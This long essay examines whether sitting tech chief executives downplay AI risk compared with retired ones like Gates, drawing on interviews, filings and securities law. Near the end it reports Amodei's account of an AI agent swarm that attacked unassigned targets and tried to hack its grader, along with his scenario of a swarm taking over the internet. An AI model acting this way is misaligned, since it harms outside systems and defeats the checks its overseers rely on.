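Pichai expects AI to disrupt work and has said that no job is safe, including his own. In late 2025 he told the BBC that "we will have to work through societal disruption" and that people would need to adapt, as Fortune (2025) reported. In a February 2026 speech to world leaders in New Delhi, published as *No technology has me dreaming bigger than AI* (2026), he said that AI would automate some roles, change others and create new careers. His example was the YouTube creator, a job that didn't exist twenty years ago. He said more than 60 million people now do it. He also said that a good outcome was "neither guaranteed nor automatic".

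Pichai explained his optimism more fully to *Hard Fork*. He has had far more medical scans than his father ever did, and each contains about ten times as much information. He expects that to grow tenfold again within ten years, so radiologists will need AI just to keep up. By this reasoning, when AI makes a service cheaper or better, people may want so much more of it that the workers stay busy.

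That has happened with many technologies, and it is a better argument than trusting that new jobs will turn up. But it holds only while meeting the extra demand still takes people. If AI reaches the point Gates worries about, where nobody has to check its work, it could read ten times as many scans without creating any more work for people. Pichai accepts that there will be disruption but rejects what he calls "overly deterministic" predictions of disaster.

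In May, the journalist Nilay Patel asked Pichai whether better marketing could close the gap between how much people use AI and how little they like it. Pichai said people's anxiety made sense because they were hearing that their jobs might go and their energy bills might rise, and he didn't think humans had evolved to process so much change. He wanted the public to have a say in how democracies use the technology.

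A month later, Pichai sidestepped AI in his address to graduates at Stanford University, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Google's Sundar Pichai chose optimism over AI at Stanford*. Some students walked out anyway, over a Google contract called Project Nimbus. It would be unfair to read much into the omission, because a graduation speech isn't a policy forum and other speakers had been booed for mentioning AI.

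Pichai told the leaders in New Delhi that governments had a vital role in setting "rules of the road" and addressing key risks. In May he welcomed the Trump administration's plan for the government to see powerful models before release, though he hadn't yet seen the final details. He said a government agency needs time to prepare if a company's model finds a weakness that could affect it. He called the approach "prudent" as long as it didn't slow things down too much, and added that the balance might shift as the technology advanced. Pichai was judging whether the government had made a reasonable start, while Gates, who called the resulting scheme empty, asked what it would do with a model that failed.

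### Other sitting chiefs

Sitting chiefs disagree with one another about as much as they disagree with Gates, sometimes within the same company. While Hassabis still ran Google DeepMind, he said in May 2026 that safety work "needs to be accelerated" and complained that economists weren't taking AI seriously enough. In July he called for "urgent action" in the "precious window" before AGI, according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*. Pichai, his boss, agrees with him about what AGI is and roughly when it might come, but speaks with less urgency. He told *Hard Fork* that he might choose different language from other people because of his role at one of the world's largest companies.

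There is a similar contrast at Microsoft. Fortune reported in May that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, had predicted that AI would automate all white-collar work within 18 months. The following month, Nadella complained about very similar announcements.

The heads of the frontier laboratories went furthest on regulation. In the five weeks or so before mid-July, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis each published a plan that included independent testing of the most capable models before release. According to Nolan's comparison, Amodei wanted an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration with the power to block a release, Hassabis preferred an industry body that would begin with voluntary reviews, and Altman proposed an international forum that would use market access as leverage. Critics replied that large laboratories, unlike their smaller rivals, already have the lawyers and compliance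 staff to cope with such rules.

Later in July, after workers at leading AI companies called for a slowdown, Altman and other industry leaders said they supported pacing AI's progress, according to CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*. They said this weeks before Gates published his essay. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories then endorsed a slower pace in September. Nadella's and Pichai's statements alone would give a misleading idea of how sitting chiefs talked about AI that summer.

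### Where the four men agree

Gates, Schmidt, Nadella and Pichai all think AI is among the most important technologies ever built and expect it to do a great deal of good. None of them wanted his own country to stop developing it while others continued. Gates, Nadella and Pichai also expect it to disrupt work and think the public has good reason to be worried.

Retired and sitting chiefs agree on some points. Gates and Nadella both fear that a small group will take most of the gains. Schmidt and Pichai both want the United States to stay ahead. Pichai said in April 2026 that America "must take the lead", according to Business Today's *Sundar Pichai’s AI warning* (2026). The sitting chiefs also differ from each other. Pichai has called the risk to civilisation "pretty high", which is blunter than anything Nadella has said about it.

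The four positions differ most clearly on which harm comes first and who should act. The table shows each one, with Nadella's and Pichai's as of the end of August 2026.

| | Harm put first | Urgency | Who is responsible | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates | Job losses in his essay; cyberattacks and engineered disease in later interviews | Imminent; the world's top priority | Governments, because companies follow market incentives | New national and international bodies, compulsory monitoring, a token tax, jobs reserved for people |
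| Schmidt | Rivalry with China; dangerous abilities spreading to the wrong people | The next few years could be decisive | The US government and American industry | More electricity and data centres, guardrails, talks with China |
| Nadella | A few models absorbing other firms' knowledge; loss of public trust | Trust has already gone; doubts that AGI will be a clear turning point | AI companies and employers | Reorganised jobs, a choice of models, data centres that benefit their towns |
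| Pichai | Disruption to work and society; also calls the underlying risk of catastrophe "pretty high" | Prepare now; AGI perhaps in three to ten years | Companies, governments and citizens together | Training, regulation that doesn't slow progress too much, cooperation as danger grows |

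## Does holding office keep a chief executive from speaking freely?

Gates says sitting chiefs are as worried as he is but sound calmer because their companies are raising money and frank talk would make that harder. This is plausible, because a sitting chief's words have consequences that a retired chief's don't. A gloomy remark from Nadella could lower Microsoft's share price, put off a customer or turn up years later in a lawsuit. These risks would give him reasons to keep such a remark to himself, but they don't show that he is privately gloomy. The reasons also vary a good deal in strength, and some pressures of the job favour speaking up.

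### The next quarter

Listed American companies report results every three months, and investors compare them with analysts' forecasts and with the company's own forecast, called "guidance". Microsoft (2026) reported revenue of $90.0 billion for the quarter that ended in June, 18% more than a year earlier, but still noted that several one-off items had affected how its results compared with its guidance.

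For *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 financial executives in late 2003 and interviewed another 20. Of those surveyed, 78% admitted to sacrificing long-term value to make profits rise more steadily. Most also said they would avoid starting a project that they expected to earn more than it cost if it meant missing analysts' forecast for the current quarter.

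Graham told Duke's Fuqua School of Business that the researchers had expected finance chiefs to hit their targets by adjusting the accounts, and were surprised when the chiefs said they changed what the business did instead. In a follow-up article, *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2006) concluded that companies trying to hit earnings targets had legally destroyed more value than the recent high-profile frauds.

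The survey is more than twenty years old, and it covers finance chiefs' financial decisions rather than chief executives' statements about danger. Still, someone who would give up a profitable project to avoid disappointing investors would probably also withhold a candid remark, since withholding it costs the company nothing.

The economist Steven Kaplan has argued that critics overstate how much American companies neglect the long term. They have made this charge since around 1980, so the damage should have shown up in profits by now, but profits have stayed high. In February 2026 Alphabet told investors that it would spend as much as $185 billion on equipment and buildings that year, when analysts had expected $119.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet Plans Record Spending in Race to Win AI Customers* (2026). So quarterly pressure doesn't stop a chief executive from making a very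 large long-term investment, although Alphabet's Sundar Pichai has some protection because the founders control most of the votes. The pressure may still affect how he talks about the investment.

There is some evidence that executives watch their words for the sake of investors. CFO Brew's *The one word CFOs often won't say* (2026) describes finance chiefs who talk about "headwinds" and "deceleration" to avoid saying "recession". They have some reason to be careful, since the Dow Jones share index fell almost 900 points when President Trump declined to rule out a recession in March 2025. According to the Risk.net article *Execs can game sentiment engines, but can they fool LLMs?*, some investors also use software to analyse what executives say on earnings calls, and executives have changed their language in response. These habits concern the economy and company performance, but if chiefs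 have learned to avoid "recession", they probably also consider the market when they speak about engineered diseases.

### Paying for the data centres

Alphabet spent $91.4 billion on lasting assets such as data centres in 2025, according to Rivkin's *Alphabet Inc (GOOG:NASDAQ)*, a stockbroker's note. Its plan for 2026 would roughly double that, to close to Microsoft's $190 billion.

Microsoft earned $40.6 billion in operating income in the June quarter. Four quarters like that would total about $162 billion, less than the $190 billion. The comparison is rough because operating income already subtracts part of the cost of equipment bought in earlier years, so Microsoft takes in more cash than that. But it helps explain why Microsoft tells investors, in its annual report for the year to June 2026, that its AI plans require "continued access to capital" and that a change in "investor sentiment"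 could raise the cost of that capital or limit what it can build.

Gates blames this kind of pressure for the silence. He told The New York Times that executives now warn one another that candour is bad for "the next trillion dollars we're trying to raise". The need to raise money weighs more on OpenAI and Anthropic than on Microsoft and Alphabet. Microsoft made $35.8 billion in net income in three months, and Alphabet made $34.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Both could still build many data centres if investors pulled back, though not as many as they plan to. A laboratory that relies on outside investors to fund its next round of computing power has much less room to risk losing their support.

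Altman told Fortune in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, which it could do better as a private company (Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). Mok doesn't doubt that the laboratory heads are sincere but warns that competition, money and politics also influence what they say in public. A company with other reasons to delay selling shares might well prefer to cite safety.

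Talk of danger may not put investors off, either. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) notes that sceptics see the laboratories' warnings as a way to make their products seem all-powerful. Gates and the sceptics could both be right, because a warning has two parts. The claim that a model will soon outperform your best engineers attracts investors, but the admission that its maker may not be able to control it invites regulation, which could delay the sales that investors are paying for. A chief executive thinking only about the next funding round would make the claim about performance and leave out the doubt about control.

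### Customers, staff and governments

Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to let Microsoft's AI agents handle its records. If Nadella said that week that agents were hard to control, the hospital's lawyers would have a good reason to wait. Microsoft warns in its annual report that AI incidents, its own or other companies', could "impair the acceptance of AI solutions". A remark from its chief executive could have some of the same effect on a nervous buyer, whereas Gates can say the same thing without losing a sale because he no longer runs the company.

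But staff, at least in the laboratories, make it harder for a chief executive to dismiss the dangers of AI. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that more than 1,100 workers called for a slowdown in July, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. They wanted the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. A laboratory head who dismissed the danger would contradict people the company can hardly replace.

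Governments can also punish executives for speaking candidly. Amodei's warnings have brought him into conflict with the White House, the Pentagon and many people in his own industry, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. "You have people attacking the person who's the most open about the downsides," Gates said. CTV News' *Bill Gates warns world unprepared for AI upheaval* predicted that Gates too would meet resistance from people in Silicon Valley and the Trump administration who blame "doomer" attitudes for AI's bad reputation. But Gates has less to lose than a sitting chief executive. When GeekWire asked whether he had taken his proposals to the administration, he replied that someone could tell him whom at the White House he should be talking to. Nadella and Pichai have to be more careful with a government that regulates their companies and buys from them.

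### What a chief's words can do in court

Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities fraud, forbids false statements about things that matter to investors. It also forbids half-truths, which mislead by leaving out an important fact. Investors who sue must show, among other things, that the speaker knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it, and that the statement caused them a loss. The rule can cover speeches and social media posts as well as formal reports. Microsoft says in its annual report that its social media posts could be important to investors, and Alphabet says much the same about its executives' accounts on X and LinkedIn. Microsoft's lawyers therefore had every reason to read Nadella's June essay on X before he posted it.

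Under the rule, a chief executive can generally stay silent about his fears unless another rule requires disclosure or his silence makes another statement misleading. Courts also tend to dismiss claims based on vague enthusiasm, which they call puffery, because no reasonable investor would rely on it. He takes a real legal risk if he gives a specific reassurance that he doesn't believe. A chief executive who was privately frightened would be safer calling AI "exciting" than calling it "safe", and safest not discussing the subject. Securities law therefore gives him a reason to be vague or silent about the danger, but no reason to deny it.

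Product liability gives a sitting chief executive another reason to say little. If AI harms someone, a lawsuit may depend on whether the company knew of the danger and gave a proper warning. Under the American rules of evidence, the other side can generally use a chief executive's statements about the company's business against the company. A remark such as "we knew teenagers were becoming dependent on it" would help a teenager's family much more than "AI carries serious risks", which doesn't refer to a particular product. A clear warning to users can even help the company's defence. Gates can be more specific because a court would be much less likely to treat his opinion as Microsoft's, although a lawyer might cite his advisory work to argue otherwise.

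The desire to persuade also encourages vagueness. *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2025) reports two experiments. In one, members of the public told others how likely certain abstract events were. In the other, academic researchers described the findings of papers to policymakers. An incentive to persuade made people 25 to 29 percentage points more likely to use words instead of numbers. They also slanted their words more than their numbers, and listeners were persuaded.

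This is a reason to be a little suspicious when Pichai is asked for the probability of catastrophe and answers "pretty high". He could mean 5% or 50%, and no later event could prove him wrong. But someone who really had no idea of the number would also answer in words, and the experiments can't distinguish that person from someone who is being deliberately vague.

### What the companies tell their investors

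Listed American companies must describe the main risks to their business every year in the "risk factors" section of their annual reports. Microsoft's latest includes several warnings that Gates might have given. The company says that people may misuse its AI products, that its efforts to stop them may fail, and that its models and training methods "may be flawed". It also says that AI companions may lead users into harmful dependence, that some uses of AI may have uneven effects on society or on vulnerable groups, and that people may need to supervise agents that act on their own.

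The letter to shareholders in Microsoft's *Annual Report 2025* describes AI as a "generational moment" that is changing every layer of the company's technology. The worries Nadella expressed publicly in 2026, including in his June interview, were mostly about trust and who profits. The company's risk factors discuss misuse and faulty models more directly than he usually does.

At Alphabet, by contrast, the warnings in the opening pages of the risk factors for 2025 are far milder than what Pichai said on Lex Fridman's podcast about the underlying risk to civilisation. The company says there that products using AI "raise ethical, technological, legal, regulatory, and other challenges" that could harm its brands and the demand for its products, and that its investments may not pay off. If chiefs gave their real views in risk factors and said only what they wanted the public to hear on podcasts,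 Pichai's remarks on the podcast should have been milder than the filing.

Risk factors are a poor guide to what a chief executive believes because companies write them partly for legal protection. A 1995 law shields companies from many lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, if they include meaningful warnings with the forecasts. Lawyers have good reason to make the list long, since adding a warning takes little effort and leaving one out could lead to an expensive lawsuit. In Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, a colleague told listeners that actual results could differ materially and referred them to the risk factors before Pichai called it "a tremendous quarter".

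Microsoft lists dependence on AI companions as a risk because it could harm the company through lawsuits, regulation or a damaged brand. A disaster that hurt millions of people would appear in the same section, and in much the same language, as a fall in demand for Windows. Microsoft also doesn't say how likely any of the AI harms are, and Gates and Nadella would need to compare their estimates of that to find out whether they disagree.

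Microsoft says that it has already seen its AI produce unintended consequences, or operate in ways inconsistent with its own policies, and that it expects to see more of this. This statement deserves more weight than the list of things that might happen, because investors could challenge a false claim about the past. The statement shows that Microsoft knows its AI sometimes misbehaves, but not that anyone there expects a catastrophe.

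### What Gates and Coxon say they heard

People who talk to chief executives may be able to reveal what they believe, even if legal documents can't. Gates gave several news organisations slightly different versions of his account in August. In the New York Times version, executives tell one another to keep quiet. In GeekWire's, people inside AI companies who admit to the downsides are told they are "hurting our PR". The first sounds like an understanding among equals, while the second could be a manager telling an employee to stop. Both versions come from Gates, so they are a single source.

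Gates told Axios that AI companies were more worried than they can say publicly, and he named many of the industry's leaders. The published article doesn't attribute a particular remark to any of them. "Worried" could also mean that an executive fears a wave of cyberattacks, extinction, or only a public backlash. Pichai has said publicly that people's anxiety about AI makes sense, so he could say the same thing to Gates over dinner without revealing any secret.

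People also adjust what they say to suit their listener. An executive talking to a visibly alarmed Gates has little reason to argue, and might say "yes, I worry about that too" to be polite. Gates could report such conversations honestly and still overestimate how frightened everyone is.

He may also have misjudged Musk, the one exception he made when he spoke to GeekWire. Musk has warned about AI for more than a decade. Mok records that Musk replied "Dario is right" on X on 12 September, when Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down.

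Jacob Coxon made a claim similar to Gates's on 8 September, when he resigned from Anthropic. He was a 27-year-old researcher in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote in a series of posts on X that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, not fake.

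Coxon had worked alongside the people he described. He told Axios that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain by "juicing up" the company's value. He still has shares in OpenAI.

But by his own account he had been at Anthropic for only four months, and paddo (2026) notes in *I Agree With Jacob* that critics put it at six weeks. His posts named none of the executives who had confided in him. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, and that he was worried about what the pressure would lead to. Someone frightened enough to resign has probably spent a lot of time with colleagues who are frightened too.

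The best support for Coxon's account came from people who still worked at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend), replied that "Jacob is correct here" and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within a decade and said the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Joe Benton, another Anthropic researcher, called the account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg.

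That is good evidence of serious fear inside one laboratory, but weaker evidence that executives hide it. Hubinger was replying to the post in which Coxon made both claims, but he went on to discuss only the danger, and he did so in public, under his own name, while working for the company. On 13 September Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". By then, any gap between private and public opinion at Anthropic had become much smaller.

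The size of the audience doesn't make Coxon more credible. More than 100 million people saw the first post within days, compared with 6.1 million for a very similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024. Lichtenberg explains this partly with Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, whether or not there is new evidence. A cascade can spread true and false warnings equally easily.

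None of this is evidence about Nadella or Pichai. Coxon worked for neither of them, and Gates, who knows Nadella well, avoided criticising Microsoft by name. The closest thing to testimony about Google comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, who left the company in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. He evidently felt that a job at Google limited what he could say, even though he wasn't its chief executive. But his decision doesn't show whether Pichai felt the same.

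Internal documents would be much better evidence than recollections. Lawsuits in the 1990s forced American tobacco companies to release theirs, so anyone could compare what executives had written to one another about smoking with what they had told the public. Until AI companies' internal documents are released in a similar way, the claim that sitting chiefs are secretly alarmed depends on witnesses who mostly don't say who told them what.

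### Other reasons to sound calm

Sitting chiefs may sincerely disagree with Gates. Nadella has given detailed reasons for expecting many competing models instead of one that outruns the rest, and he did so in long interviews where he could have kept to generalities. He could have made up this theory to hide a fear of AI, or talked himself into it, but the theory isn't evidence that he did. There is also no measurement of the risk to settle the disagreement. Even Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate, and Mok complains that the best experts have to rely on such figures. Two well-informed people could therefore look at the same models and honestly give very different answers.

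Some people who have left big technology companies are also calm about AI. In Axios' *Bill Gates, other tech leaders reflect on AI fears*, Mike Schroepfer, Meta's former chief technology officer, said the conversation was missing "the idea we have agency" and that he had faith in people to make good decisions. He was speaking to a reporter who had begun asking interviewees to drop their talking points. She also found that some of the others "retreat to safe language", so she would probably have noticed an evasive answer.

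A sitting chief may also see more of what AI can't yet do. The Miami Herald reports that about 15 million people pay for Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, which analysts consider low for a company of its size, and that business customers have complained about the price. Nadella hears about those customers all the time. Gates changed his mind because of a close look at Claude Code, one of the most impressive AI tools available, working on the subject he knows best. Each could be generalising from an unusual sample.

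Nadella's sample may well be the better one for predicting job losses over the next year or two, since a company that can't get any use out of AI won't replace its staff with it. But slow sales of office software are much less helpful for judging misuse, because a criminal doesn't need to train a workforce or persuade a finance department, and one capable user may be enough to do great harm.

Boards may also choose optimists. Few would hire a chief executive who thought the company's main product might be a disaster, and someone who thought so would be less likely to want the job. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Manju Puri gave psychological tests to senior executives and found that chief executives were significantly more optimistic than the general public. If optimism is why Nadella and Pichai sound calm, they aren't holding anything back, and they would probably sound much the same after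 they retired.

But selection doesn't explain why Gates became alarmed. Nobody chose him to run Microsoft, which he co-founded, and he was one of technology's best-known optimists while he ran it and long afterwards. Schmidt is a fairer test, because Google's founders hired him from outside. He is still optimistic about what AI can do for the economy, even when describing how a race to build it could end with one country bombing another's data centres.

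## Do the facts fit the idea that office keeps chiefs quiet?

If holding office keeps chiefs quiet, their warnings should become starker after they leave. Chiefs whom shareholders can't remove should talk more like retired ones, and people still in office should rarely warn at all, least of all about their own companies. Most of these predictions are wrong, though parts of Eric Schmidt's and Geoffrey Hinton's careers fit the idea quite well.

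### Gates, 2015 to 2026

In January 2015 Gates wrote on Reddit that he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence". He expected machines to take over many jobs first, which would be good if people managed it well, and thought the danger would come a few decades later. He said he agreed with Elon Musk and didn't understand why some people weren't concerned. At the time he was a Microsoft director and Nadella's technology adviser.

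In September 2017, Gates and Nadella gave a joint interview to The Wall Street Journal's magazine. Gates said that he disagreed with Musk and that the control problem Musk worried about wasn't imminent. This is closer to his earlier statement than it sounds, since a danger that is decades away isn't imminent. But his tone had changed a good deal, even though he still held the same posts at Microsoft.

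By 2023 Bill Gates had been off Microsoft's board for three years, so if office keeps chiefs quiet, he should have been franker. That March, Musk and thousands of others signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Gates told Reuters that asking one group to pause wouldn't solve the problem. On 30 May he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, which put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Six weeks later he published an essay called "The risks of AI are real but manageable". In it he pointed out that people hadn't banned cars after the first crash, but had brought in speed limits, licences and safety standards.

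Bill Gates began 2026 as an optimist "with footnotes", according to 虎嗅网's *比尔·盖茨首次呼吁AI减速，科技巨头资本开支仍持续增长* (2026), a Chinese commentary on his August essay. In that essay, he wrote that this was the first time he had wanted a new technology to develop more slowly. The largest change in his public position therefore came 26 years after he stepped down as chief executive and six years after he left the board.

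His relationship with Microsoft had cooled by the spring of 2026, and he may have felt freer to speak after that. His own explanation is AI's progress, especially in programming, but he would probably say that whether or not the cooler relationship played a part.

Dario Amodei's record makes Gates's explanation more believable, because Amodei changed his mind in the same year without changing jobs. In January he wrote in an essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable. In September he argued for slowing it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). One of his main reasons was the speed of progress. He said it had increased drastically since about the summer because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* reports that he called this growth a "warning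 sign". He also writes that pausing made little sense in 2023, when Gates rejected it too. Retirement can't explain Amodei's change of mind, so it probably isn't needed to explain Gates's.

### Schmidt and Hinton

Schmidt's record fits the idea better. In June 2016, when he was Alphabet's executive chairman, he and Sebastian Thrun, who had started Google's self-driving car project, wrote a Fortune article headlined "Let's Stop Freaking Out About Artificial Intelligence". When someone at a Stockholm conference that month raised the danger of computers that want to destroy humanity, Schmidt asked whether people wouldn't notice and start turning the computers off. In May 2018 he told an audience in Paris that Musk was "exactly wrong" about AI. He was no longer chairman by then but was still a director and technical adviser.

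Eric Schmidt's last role at Google ended in 2020. In May 2023 he told a meeting of chief executives in London that AI was an existential risk, by which he meant that very many people could be harmed or killed. In December 2024 he told ABC News that once a system could improve itself, people should seriously think about unplugging it, though eight years earlier he had cited the off switch as a reason not to worry.

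Schmidt played down the danger while he was at Alphabet and warned about it after he left, but he could have meant what he said both times. The AI of 2016 could beat a champion at the board game Go but couldn't write a usable page of code. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, between his two sets of remarks. He had also spent several years chairing a government commission on AI and national security, which gave him other reasons to think about danger.

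People who stayed at their companies help separate the effect of leaving from the effect of better AI. Eric Horvitz, who ran Microsoft's main research laboratory, told the BBC in January 2015 that he fundamentally didn't think people would lose control of AI. In May 2023, as Microsoft's chief scientific officer, he signed the extinction statement. When the television programme *60 Minutes* asked Pichai in April 2023 whether the speed of the technology kept him up at night, he said "absolutely". Both men became more worried, or at least more willing to say so, without leaving. Schmidt's position would probably have shifted somewhat too if he had stayed at Alphabet. Leaving may explain the rest of his shift, but nobody can say how much that is.

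Hinton's case is easier to interpret because he explained what had changed and when. He had worked at Google for ten years and was 75 when he resigned. In May 2023 he told The New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or even longer, but no longer thought so. He had changed his mind while still at Google, and he left so that he could talk about it without worrying about the company's business. "As long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that," he told MIT Technology Review. He also said that Google had acted very responsibly.

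This is the best evidence that a job can limit what someone says about AI. Hinton seems to have set the limit himself, out of consideration for his employer. As a scientist, he could have said he thought AI might kill us without shareholders calling for his removal. A chief executive would presumably feel more constrained.

But four weeks after Hinton's resignation from Google became public, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of Google DeepMind's founders, signed the extinction statement while still working for the company. They could evidently endorse one sentence about AI in general, but Hinton wanted to give many interviews about what could go wrong, and he would have had to answer questions about Google in each of them.

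### Chiefs whom shareholders can't remove

Microsoft's shares carry one vote each, and no investor holds much more than a tenth of them. If enough shareholders lost patience with Nadella, they could replace the directors who employ him. At Meta, which owns Facebook and trains its own AI models, Mark Zuckerberg controls about 60% of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Meta's share price fell by nearly two-thirds in 2022, when investors were furious about his spending on virtual reality, but he stayed in his job and continued the spending.

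If fear of shareholders keeps chiefs quiet, Zuckerberg should be among the frankest people in the industry. He may well be frank, but he isn't alarmed. In 2017 he called talk of doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible". In September 2026 he rejected a coordinated slowdown, Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. He argued that each laboratory already has an incentive to train its models safely, partly because it faces "significant liability" if they do harm. He also told Axios that he worried more about centralisation, where only some people, businesses or countries have the most powerful AI, than about any of the specific risks others describe. Nadella, whom shareholders could remove, supported "deliberate pacing" the same month.

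Alphabet is a mixed case. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half the votes, so they can force Pichai out but outside investors can't. As the idea predicts, Pichai has been blunter than Nadella about the chance of catastrophe. But the founders aren't asking him to be cautious. In February 2025 Brin told the staff working on Google's Gemini models that the final race to AGI was under way, and recommended a 60-hour week. Because Pichai answers to Brin, he has more to fear from falling behind in that race than from a bad quarter.

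In an October 2026 interview with the *Big Technology Podcast*, Pichai said that having enough computing power to stay at the frontier was non-negotiable, according to 龙 in *谷歌CEO最新访谈*. He said Google's cloud business, which rents computers to other companies, was giving up revenue in the short term so that Google's researchers could use those computers. Dominguez (2026) draws the same point from the interview in *Almost 25 Trillion Tokens in 72 Hours*. Pichai therefore has some of Gates's freedom from quarterly results, and Google is using it to develop AI faster.

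Zuckerberg's voting control doesn't protect him from lawsuits, regulators or staff departures, so he isn't as free as Gates. With only three companies to compare, temperament could also easily account for the differences. Still, Gates himself stresses the investor-pressure part of the explanation, and Zuckerberg, the chief with the least to fear from investors, is one of the least alarmed.

### Who warned before September 2026

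Sitting chiefs had been warning about AI for years by the time Gates accused the industry of hiding its worry. Sam Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed the extinction statement in May 2023, while each was running a frontier laboratory. Gates, a retired chief, signed it too, so all four had already publicly agreed about the danger in general.

Nadella, Pichai and Zuckerberg didn't sign the sentence. But Horvitz, Kevin Scott (Microsoft's chief technology officer) and James Manyika (a senior vice-president at Google), who all rank just below their chief executives, did. One would expect this if the highest office makes people careful. One would also expect it if the signers knew more about AI than their bosses, or if somebody decided that one or two signatures per company were enough.

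Something similar happened in July 2026, when 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signers say that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, so that the world would have the option of slowing that research to gain time. This is a more modest request than the slowdown that news reports said they demanded.

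Amodei signed as Anthropic's chief executive. Google's signers included Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Anca Dragan, who leads work on AI safety. Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's AI division, also signed, and wrote that society might not be ready for how fast AI is progressing. Zuckerberg, whom nobody can remove as Meta's chief, rejected coordinated pacing two months later, so at least one senior scientist there felt able to take a different position from his in public.

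According to the statement, companies don't slow down because each is under "intense competitive pressure" not to do so alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added in a personal comment that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally. Gates's explanation, by contrast, is about fundraising. Gao describes people who may be open about their fear but won't act on it unless their rivals do too.

Altman responded that OpenAI might need to pace its work to give society time "to harden around these new capability levels", according to The AI Report's *AI leaders call for slowdown*. Altman, Musk and Nadella had also endorsed the standards body that Hassabis proposed. All this came before Gates's August essay. Gates told Axios that the companies were even more worried than they admitted, and he may be right, but by then several of their leaders were publicly expressing worry.

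### 12 September 2026

The warnings became more frequent in early September. On the 6th, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Two days later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that executives were more frightened than they sounded. That same week, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote in a company post that OpenAI would support international ways of deciding when AI development should slow or stop, even if that held back its own models.

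Amodei published his essay on 12 September. His reasons included the speed of progress and the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. He describes a swarm of AI agents that attacked targets nobody had told them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system grading them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei thinks that a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the whole internet within six to twelve months, by infecting machines and controlling them as a network. He notes that less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including his own.

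Amodei proposes three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators employee-level access, so that they can check its safety practices and examine both its training process and its finished models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Governments would help where the law makes this difficult, as competition law does when rivals agree to hold back a product. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China. He committed Anthropic to the first step immediately, whatever others did, but the other two depend on other companies and governments.

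He uses "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make each model safe and to let outsiders confirm it, while training continues. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models are capable enough for researchers to learn from their failures. But he writes that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would overtake them.

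According to Berkowitz's timeline, Musk posted his agreement an hour after the essay appeared. He had pointedly stayed out of the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown, although he had signed the 2023 letter. At half past twelve, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At seven in the evening, Hassabis wrote that the details needed work but the direction was right. Altman later added that progress would still be rapid but should be "slower than it otherwise could be", and that safety measures were worth their significant costs.

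Hassabis gave Google's reply that day. Pichai discussed the use of AI to build AI in his October interview, and sounded much calmer than Amodei. He said AI agents and human researchers were now working together on new models, but that this was still a long way from a runaway process nobody controls. He also argued that Google needed the best models because it uses them to build the next ones. He and Amodei agree that AI is helping to build AI, but disagree about how close that is to getting out of control.

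Nadella replied personally, writing that AI wasn't worth pursuing unless it helped humanity and stayed under human control. He welcomed the "deliberate pacing needed to get alignment right" and liked the idea of evaluators working inside the companies. But he insisted that a handful of organisations must not control the process, and wanted other countries, other parts of the industry and universities to have a say. That position is consistent with his June essay and with Microsoft's commercial interests. Still, he said publicly, while running a listed company, that the technology it sells may need to develop more slowly.

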